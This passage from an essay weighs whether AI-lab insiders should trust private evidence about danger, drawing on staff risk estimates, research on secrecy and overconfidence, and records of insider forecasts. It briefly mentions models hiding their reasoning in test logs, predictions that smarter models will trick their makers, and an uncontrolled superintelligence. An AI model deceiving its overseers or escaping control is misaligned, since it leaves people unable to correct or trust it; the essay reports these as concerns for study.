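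No comparable survey of frontier lab staff exists. The closest is an anonymous questionnaire from AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The group has promised a report. It recruits through selected channels to verify that respondents work at the labs, and people who answer a whistleblowing organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues. The only other evidence is the figures that a few current and former employees have given in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them.

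| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey | Median 10%, upper quartile 25% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
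| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger and Nanda gave roughly the survey's median, but for a narrower outcome and, in Hubinger's case, a shorter period, so they are more pessimistic than the typical researcher. Irving's and Williams's estimates are well into the top quarter. All four chose to publish a number, so the table cannot show what a typical lab employee would have answered. People can also mean different things by the same number. In a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

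In other surveys, researchers describe their worries without giving probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Nearly a quarter mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and far fewer mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. These answers are compatible with AI Impacts' results, since a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something they expect to happen. By late 2026, concern about the pace of AI development was common outside the labs. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

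The clearest gap in expectations about the speed of AI progress is between the labs' leaders and everyone else. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Leaders of frontier companies have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel's median expert expects much slower progress (summarized in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). But chief executives have investors to persuade, so their public forecasts are a poor guide to what their staff think.

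The panel's members also disagree widely with each other. The most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance, and the least optimistic quarter a 30% chance, that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics). An insider can therefore find qualified outsiders who share her expectations.

### The Palisade interviews

In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives their behaviour, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It has put twelve of them online. Irving compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Daniel Kokotajlo says that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

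Palisade concedes in its Q&A, which SMARTmania summarises, that its sample of interviewees is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and safety team members are over-represented. Palisade also says there that it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight and went on to direct Palisade.

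The twelve interviews show that some people who have worked on these systems think the systems could lead to catastrophe, and why. They can't show how common that view is. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* observes that the interviewees offer no shared solution. The interviews also contain almost nothing about whether a leak would reduce the risks.

### How much agreement is worth

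The twelve interviewees may share errors because they learned to think about AI from the same people. Statisticians have a formula for how much that reduces the value of their agreement. Let each of n people make an estimate with an error of variance σ², and let the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of

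σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent witnesses:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The Axios report on fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic relied on at least 24 sources, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent sources.

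| People in agreement | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Palisade interviewees | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 24 Axios sources | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of witnesses never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people join in. Adding people with different backgrounds helps much more than adding colleagues. Twelve insiders and twelve outsiders, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups, count as 3.7 independent witnesses, nearly twice the effective number for 24 insiders.

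Nobody has measured ρ among lab staff, and the spread of their opinions doesn't reveal it. Estimates that run from 10% to 70% show that individuals differ, but an error they all shared would shift every estimate by the same amount without changing the spread.

The correlation between people's errors also depends on the question. If 24 people each examined a model's test records and reported that the model had hidden its reasoning, it is very unlikely that they all made the same mistake. But one of the Axios researchers was making a prediction, that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Twenty-four people who have read the same arguments could easily all be wrong about that prediction for the same reason.

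The engineer's opinion is as exposed to shared error as her colleagues' opinions are, so shared error gives her no reason to favour her own. Suppose the twelve who have read the logs estimate the value of a leak at 1 on average, with the same prior as before. If their errors are independent, they should expect the leak to be worth 0.92. If the correlation is 0.5, they should expect only 0.65, not much more than the 0.5 that one person with an estimate of 1 should expect. The more error they share, the closer all twelve should move to the prior.

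### Whether unusual views are wrong

An insider can answer that selection explains how a group came to hold its views but doesn't show that the views are false. Selection is a reason to doubt those views only to the extent that it was unrelated to accuracy. People who took rapid AI progress seriously when most academics dismissed the idea may have joined the labs because they understood the subject better.

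There is some support for this among people with no connection to the labs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which participants predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median member of the public 2037, and the median superforecaster 2028. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds, and they were included for that record, not for enthusiasm about AI. Some insiders' forecasts, including Kokotajlo's, can also now be checked, and how they turned out is better evidence than how the forecasters came to join a lab.

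Outsiders are also self-selected, so they are not a neutral group to compare insiders with. Academics who study AI include people who turned down lab jobs because they thought the work harmful or the claims inflated. If the engineer should lower her estimate because she chose to join a lab, a professor who chose not to should adjust his views too.

Some insiders held no unusual views when they joined. David Robinson came to OpenAI in 2023 doubting both AI triumphalism and predictions of doom, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He led the writing of its safety reports and resigned after three years, no longer sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that Robinson is still not especially worried about extinction and objects mainly to how carelessly the companies behave. Because his views changed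 after he was hired, differences in who applies and who gets hired can't explain the change.

### Testimony that costs the speaker

The counter-reply also concerns motive. In her Palisade interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind responds to the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing, meant to make the product seem powerful. She says viewers should distrust her because a lab pays her. Mowshowitz replies that companies using fear to sell their products would not discourage employees from spreading it. But an employee who mentions extinction is not always defying her employer, since Amodei himself called in September for the industry to slow down.

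Testimony is stronger when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign one of its non-disparagement agreements. He told the *New York Times* that he expected the refusal to lose him vested shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its stock vests after six. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Mills (2026), who first reported this in *Scoop*. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Those shares give him a reason to criticise Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. However, he accused both companies, and his criticism of OpenAI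 could lower the value of his own shares.

An employee's warning is stronger evidence of what they believe if giving it costs them money. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of employees who believe their lab is dangerous would say so if it cost them nothing, and that 10% of those who don't believe it would also say so, because it is fashionable or makes them seem important. Hearing an employee say it would then triple the odds that they believe it. If speaking out cost a fortune, perhaps 2% of the believers and only 0.1% of the others would still do it, and hearing it would multiply the odds by twenty.

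Those odds concern what the speaker believes. Coxon said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but his fear is still a forecast, and the sacrifice doesn't make it less likely that he shares an error with former colleagues.

As with leaks, the people willing to sacrifice a lot to speak out tend to be those with the highest estimates of the good it will do. When someone makes such a sacrifice to give a warning, outsiders therefore learn that he is sincere, but also that his estimate is probably near the top of the range among people with the same information.

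The engineer already knows she is sincere, so her willingness to lose her job gives her no evidence about whether she is right. She can learn more by comparing what she thinks now with what she thought when she applied. If she already expected AI to end in disaster, she needed little persuading by the logs, and she should check whether they would alarm someone who didn't expect it. If she arrived as a sceptic, as Robinson did, something inside the lab changed her mind, and she has to work out whether it was the evidence or the people she worked with.

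## How secrecy and lab life affect confidence

In late 1968, before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger about what access to secrets would do to his judgment. Kissinger was about to enter government for the first time and receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. Ellsberg had held several himself. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints the warning from his memoir, *Secrets*.

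Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first be exhilarated by so much new information, and then, for about two weeks, feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without it. He would then forget that he had ever lacked the information, and think everyone who still lacked it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to realise how much the secret reports left out and how often they were wrong.

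In the meantime, he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the clearances. As he listened, he would be thinking, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said people find this exercise so torturous that they give it up and stop listening. He had seen it happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

Elga recommends asking what an adviser would believe if she had one's own evidence, which is almost the question that the officials Ellsberg described gave up asking. The engineer may start out asking how a reporter or a congressional aide would judge a leak if they had read her logs, but tire of the question within months, even though reporters and aides are the people who know most about the consequences of acting.

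Ellsberg recalled only his own experience, and nobody has tested whether lab employees go through the same stages. But psychologists have tested several of the habits he described, mostly on people who held no secrets.

### Judging information by its secrecy

People tend to think better of information when they believe it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) showed this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, 97 people recruited online played State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each politician. The researchers told some of them that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse.

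*How secrecy can distort data* (2013) reports that support averaged 2.53 on a five-point scale when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable ones were. In the second experiment, 56 students read two real 1995 policy papers about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. They rated the quality of the National Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 on average if they thought it had been classified, and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public.

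The third experiment used a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Van Boven and Judd report in their New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, that participants who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the officials who relied on it had made wiser decisions.

Secret information may really be better. Dick Heuer raised this objection in a comment on *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013), a blog post about the experiments. He asked what evidence showed that a classified report was less likely to be accurate than a newspaper report of the same event. Another commenter replied that the participants had judged identical information, so the label alone must have changed their ratings. The experiments show that people respond to the label, but not that trusting secret reports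 is usually a mistake.

The effect was also modest, with secrecy raising the average rating from 6.93 to 7.46 across both papers in the second experiment. The participants were students and members of the public, but professionals may have a similar habit. National Intelligence University (2021) describes a strong preference for classified over open information in the American intelligence agencies, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets*, written by a former military intelligence officer, points out that a classification marking is meant to keep a report from an adversary and doesn't indicate whether the report is reliable. He thinks the same applies to any non-public information.

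This bias should affect the engineer's view of her logs less than her view of things she can't check, such as a rumour about another team's project. She can read the logs line by line to see what the model did, so she has less need to rely on a label. The third experiment suggests that the bias could even make her less likely to leak. If she knows that her executives have seen confidential material that she has not, she may assume too readily that they had good reasons to keep the launch date.

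Secrecy also leaves fewer people to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* makes this point about government reports compiled from public sources. If the engineer has misread a log that only twelve people can open, one of the other eleven has to catch the mistake.

### More information, more confidence

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students a patient's case history in four parts. After each part they answered the same multiple-choice questions about the patient and said how confident they were. They became steadily more confident as they read, but their accuracy hardly changed. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

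Later experiments found the same pattern among experienced people. Eight horse-race handicappers predicted winners from 5 facts about each horse, then from 10, 20 and 40. Collins, in *Additional information*, reports that they picked the winner 17% of the time with both 5 and 40 facts, while their confidence rose from 19% to more than 30%. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. In one, college football experts predicted game results from statistics without knowing which teams were playing.

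| Who judged | Information | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp's psychologists and students | From one part of the case history to all four | 26% to 28% | 33% to 53% |
| Horse-race handicappers | From 5 facts to 40 | 17% to 17% | 19% to over 30% |
| College football experts | From 6 statistics per team to 30 | 63% to 67% | 68% to 79% |

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't account for how little of the extra information they can use. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) adds that having more facts makes it easier for people to choose the ones that fit the story they already favour. An insider with thousands of pages of test records has many facts to choose from.

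Extra information can even make judgments worse. In a betting experiment with real money (*The illusion of knowledge*, 2007), sports fans earned less when they knew the teams' names, yet still believed the names had helped them.

The football experts did become slightly better judges, though. As they went from six statistics to 30, their confidence rose by 11 percentage points and their accuracy by 4, so a little over a third of their extra confidence was justified. The handicappers became more confident without becoming more accurate. These results suggest that an insider should trust her logs less than she is inclined to, but that the logs may still improve her judgment.

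Having too little information is also a common cause of error, and outsiders are more exposed to it. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, note that people often estimate badly because they collect and consider too few relevant facts. They found that people who look for reasons they might be wrong collected more information and made better estimates.

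The kind of information matters too. In these experiments, the later facts were mostly similar to the earlier ones, such as another measure of a horse's past form. The engineer's first log was unlike anything the public had seen, so it could reasonably change her mind a great deal. The fiftieth log showing similar behaviour should add much less, but judging by these studies, it will probably still raise her confidence.

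Weather forecasters are a rare exception to the general pattern of overconfidence. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that it rained about as often as forecasters said it would. Forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, while an employee who predicts that a model will deceive its makers may wait years to find out.

### Talking to people who agree

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they tend to lean further that way, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported in 1969 that French secondary-school students' liking for President de Gaulle and dislike of Americans both grew after group discussion.

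David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested the effect on political questions in 2005. They brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants wrote down their views anonymously before and after. The Boulder groups moved to the left and the Colorado Springs groups to the right, and the views within each group became more alike.

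One explanation is that people in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. They may also count one argument several times. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and a colleague has an argument that should double the odds. If she hears it from him and weighs it correctly, her estimate rises to 33%. If she hears it from five colleagues who all got it from him, and treats each as separate evidence, she doubles the odds five times and her estimate rises to 89%.

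Secrecy makes this more likely, because the engineer may discuss the logs only with people cleared to read them. The staff are also somewhat alike to begin with, because of selection. The twelve people who can read the logs can't consult an outside professor who might be more sceptical or more alarmed than they are.

Polarization can produce complacency as easily as alarm, though, depending on how the group first leaned. A safety team that discusses deception every week may talk itself into panic, while a product team that regards odd behaviour in tests as a nuisance may come to ignore it. The engineer's manager may also be overconfident, because he too has colleagues who agree with him.

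### Trusting one's own experience

An insider may trust her judgment because she works with the models every day. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested a belief of this kind in a randomized trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR paid 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task.

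The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Once they had finished, after many hours of using the tools, they still estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

The programmers were much better at predicting how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They could see how long a task took with AI, but not how long the same task would have taken without it. The engineer is in a similar position, because she can see what the model did but can never see the outcomes both with and without a leak.

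Outsiders predicted the trial's result less accurately than the programmers who took part. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, none of whom had done the tasks, to predict the result. The economists expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine-learning experts 38%. The programmers also wrongly expected AI to save time, but they expected a smaller saving.

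METR began a new experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that with AI the ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the people keenest on AI refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The programmers' belief that AI saved them time was wrong in early 2025 but probably right a year later.

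In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two measures. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

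METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR's tentative explanation is that knowing about the 2025 trial brought their estimates closer to the truth, but it also says they may have overcorrected or may do different work. If METR's guess is right, an insider who knows about a particular bias can correct for some of it. METR also advises AI companies that survey their staff on this question to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than the people using the tools.

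### Money and status

The influences described so far could make an insider either too alarmed or too calm, but money mostly pushes her towards calm. An employee with shares in the lab has a reason to find the evidence of danger unconvincing, and this can affect her judgment even if she is honest.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how early such a bias can take hold in an experiment published in 1995. Participants read testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. They played the two sides in pairs and tried to agree on a settlement. They also guessed privately what a judge would award. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed higher than those playing the driver, although both had read the same testimony and would earn a bonus for a good guess.

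When participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Self-interest seems to have affected their judgment mostly while they were reading. Lab employees usually receive their shares long before they see an alarming log, so they are like the participants who knew their side from the start.

Status can affect confidence in a similar way. The reputation of a person who has spent years building a model depends partly on that model, and an employee who keeps raising doubts about a launch may lose the regard of her colleagues. But warning about AI can also bring status. Some employees have friends and readers outside the lab who admire people who give such warnings, and a prominent warning can quickly make someone well known.

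Financial interest also changes how much the engineer should defer to a colleague who opposes the leak. In the A + B example, one opponent who had seen B lowered the estimate of V from 2.50 to 0.90. Suppose this colleague's shares make him underrate the leak by 1, and the engineer knows this. He would then oppose the leak if he read A as anything below −2, whereas before it had to be below −4. His opposition is therefore weaker evidence against the leak, and she should lower her estimate only to 1.52.

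She should apply the same test to herself. If she holds shares and the logs still alarm her, money is unlikely to explain her alarm, although polarization or misplaced confidence still could. If she has sold her shares, or owns shares in a rival, she can't rule out money this way.

### How large the correction should be

These findings support the view that insiders are probably surer than they should be. But most of the evidence is averages from students, handicappers and programmers doing other tasks. None of it measures how well lab employees judge danger, and the results vary too much to estimate how overconfident they are. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 percentage points for the football experts at the start, by 12 when they had all their statistics, and by about 25 for Oskamp's readers at the end.

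The A + B example can show the effects of different amounts of overconfidence. The employee read A as 1 and B as 2, four people who had not seen B opposed the act, and she ended up with an estimate of 1.46. That estimate was based on the assumptions that her error on A had a standard deviation of 1 and that she saw B exactly. Suppose she was overconfident about both, and her errors really had a standard deviation of 2 on A and 1 on B.

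| How good her readings really are | What she should think the act is worth |
|---|---|
| As good as she believes | 1.46 |
| Worse than she believes on A | 1.05 |
| Worse than she believes on B | 0.46 |
| Worse than she believes on both | 0.05 |
| Worse on A, and she has never seen the logs | −0.95 |

Correcting for overconfidence on both counts removes nearly all of the employee's case for acting. The logs still leave her better informed and raise her estimate from −0.95 to 0.05, so she should be almost indifferent, whereas a person with no access should be clearly against the act.

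A bias in one direction would also matter. If life at the lab had led her to read B as 2 when the logs supported only 1.5, correcting for that too would lower her estimate from 0.05 to −0.20. Owning shares in the company might have biased her reading the other way, and she would then have to revise her estimate upwards. If she knows only that insiders are biased, she can't tell which row of the table applies to her, or even whether to revise up or down.

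The outsiders who oppose her are probably overconfident about A too, since people are most overconfident on hard questions. If the four opponents' readings of A are as noisy as hers really are, their opposition is weaker evidence, and the 0.05 rises to 0.25. They may also dismiss information they can't see, as the new official in Ellsberg's warning realises he has done for years.

Kissinger's secrets could stay classified for decades, so he would have had few chances to discover that a report had misled him. Lab secrets tend to come out sooner. An employee who was shocked by a model's abilities in spring can often see by the end of the year what outsiders thought of them, and compare that with what she expected. The comparison helps her judge how far to trust her readings of B. She learns much less about A, unless somebody else has leaked something similar and she can follow what happened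 next.

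## How insiders' warnings and forecasts have turned out

Insiders can check their own forecasts against what happened, and outsiders can check the ones insiders have published. Since at least 2019, current and former lab employees have made public predictions about what AI models would be able to do, how dangerous a model or company was, and what would follow from speaking out or holding back.

A correct prediction supports the insider's objection only if private evidence helped her make it. If outsiders made the same prediction from public information, her access had little to do with her being right.

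### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known record, and it began before he was an insider. In August 2021, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which described how AI might develop each year from 2022 to 2026. OpenAI hired him about a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

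In the story, companies sell chatbots that people enjoy but find unreliable, and the revenue covers the cost of training within a year or so. America and China fight over computer chips. By 2025 developers care more about making models "run longer" before they answer than about making them bigger, which is roughly what happened with reasoning models such as o1.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) divides the story's first three years into 35 predictions. Its yearly counts add up to 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later co-authored work with Kokotajlo. He found the technical predictions more accurate than the social ones, and thought Kokotajlo had been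 too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked Kokotajlo how he had made his predictions. He described methods that didn't need private evidence. He said he had thought through the implications of existing technology, asking at each stage what the obvious next step was, and had extended trends that other researchers had published. He also felt he had been lucky with some of the exact years.

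Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI until 2024. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about two years. Their summary lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things they drew on.

Kokotajlo's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting the 15 numerical predictions equally gives an average of 75%, but the graders preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power.

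*AI 2027* predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, close to the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI reached. It was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the best was 74.5%. Faulty checks may explain part of that shortfall. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the problems models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

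The scenario also gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas the graders put the real lead among American companies at two months or less. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027 in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A scorecard with the same title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), which was partly written with AI, rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the rest as undecided. The wrong prediction was that open models would fall behind. Both errors were about other companies, whose internal work an employee of one lab cannot see.

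There is no sign that working at OpenAI made Kokotajlo a more accurate forecaster, but it would be unfair to conclude that it made him a worse one. The two forecasts covered different periods and were graded in different ways, and forecasting a fast-moving scenario is riskier than describing the next chatbot.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei's forecast is a better test of private evidence because it concerned something his own company could measure. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing nearly all of it within a year. He was talking about code in general, though later arguments about the forecast mostly concerned Anthropic.

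About seven months later he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams and "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) disputes this. It estimates that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged, meaning added to a shared codebase. Including single-use scripts might bring the figure close to 90%.

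Private conversations with Anthropic employees helped the post's author, an outsider, correct Amodei, the chief executive. An Anthropic employee had also told a conference that the figure was 90%, which the author thinks was false. Amodei had a reason to want the forecast to look right. He may also have had only a vague idea of the number, because a chief executive does not measure it himself.

Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, also graded the forecast false, though she thought the number of lines was the wrong thing to measure. But the forecast looked better as time passed. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-written, according to Fortune (2026). Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year after it was made. The blogger had saved it expecting to laugh at it, but concluded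 that Amodei's main fault was being too facile. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. That is a large increase from early 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with Cherny's number.

Insiders correctly predicted the change but expected it too early. Their statements about the present were also less reliable than measurements, even though the present should be easier to judge than the future.

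### What outsiders expected

AI experts outside the labs, by contrast, often underestimated progress. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

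Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also greatly underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters expected even less progress, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On these questions, the labs' optimism was closer to the truth than outside experts' caution.

But other outsiders did well without access. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve in 2025. Most were junior AI professionals or students, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They therefore resembled lab staff in outlook, even if only a few of them had access.

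| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
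| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts of research and mathematics scores were almost exact. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Some of the respondents' advantage over the institute's panel may be due to the two groups predicting results on different tests.

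A lab researcher has also made an accurate forecast from public data. In 2025, Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic extended a trend that METR had published and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.

These cases support the insider's answer to the selection argument. People who expected fast progress were unusual, and labs attracted them, but they were closer to right than most of their critics. The cases give much weaker support to the claim that inside evidence made them right. An outsider who took the public trends seriously could have reached the same view, as Kokotajlo did.

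The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its hit rate of 48% is a rough base rate for comparison with the 54% for Kokotajlo's 2021 story. The standard error of the difference is about ten percentage points, so the two rates are statistically indistinguishable, even before allowing for how hard each set of predictions was.

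### GPT-2

Predictions of danger are harder to judge, because a danger that never happens may have been imaginary, or people may have prevented it. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is hard to judge for the same reason.

OpenAI staff who had tried the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text, found it convincing enough to worry about fake news and spam. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, so outsiders had to judge it from that and the company's samples. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, academic language researchers were largely critical. Some thought the model was nothing special, and others suspected that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity.

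OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases were meant to leave time to weigh each version's risks and benefits. In August, OpenAI (2019) said that misuse of the version it had just published, or a partner's findings, could still change its plans for the full version.

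OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. By then its partners had tested two of the original worries. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for one less than a quarter of its size. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

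The staff were right that GPT-2 could write convincing text, and outsiders who called it nothing special look mistaken now, since GPT-3 and ChatGPT came out of the same line of work. But the staff were wrong about what people would do with GPT-2 itself, or at least about how soon they would do it. In 2024 Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, compared AI risk to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024). Willison adds that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

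The delay may have prevented some misuse in 2019, but nobody can check what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February.

### LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was assigned to test whether the company's chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. After months of conversations with it, he decided that it was sentient. He took this claim to his managers, who rejected it. In June 2022 he went public in the *Washington Post* and published a transcript. Google put him on paid leave and dismissed him in July.

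Lemoine had evidence that the public lacked, but so did many of his colleagues. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. As argued earlier, their silence alone is weak evidence, because anyone who agreed with him could see the risk of saying so. But Google also said that a team of ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. The team was informed and gave an explicit opinion, although its members worked for a company with an interest in the answer.

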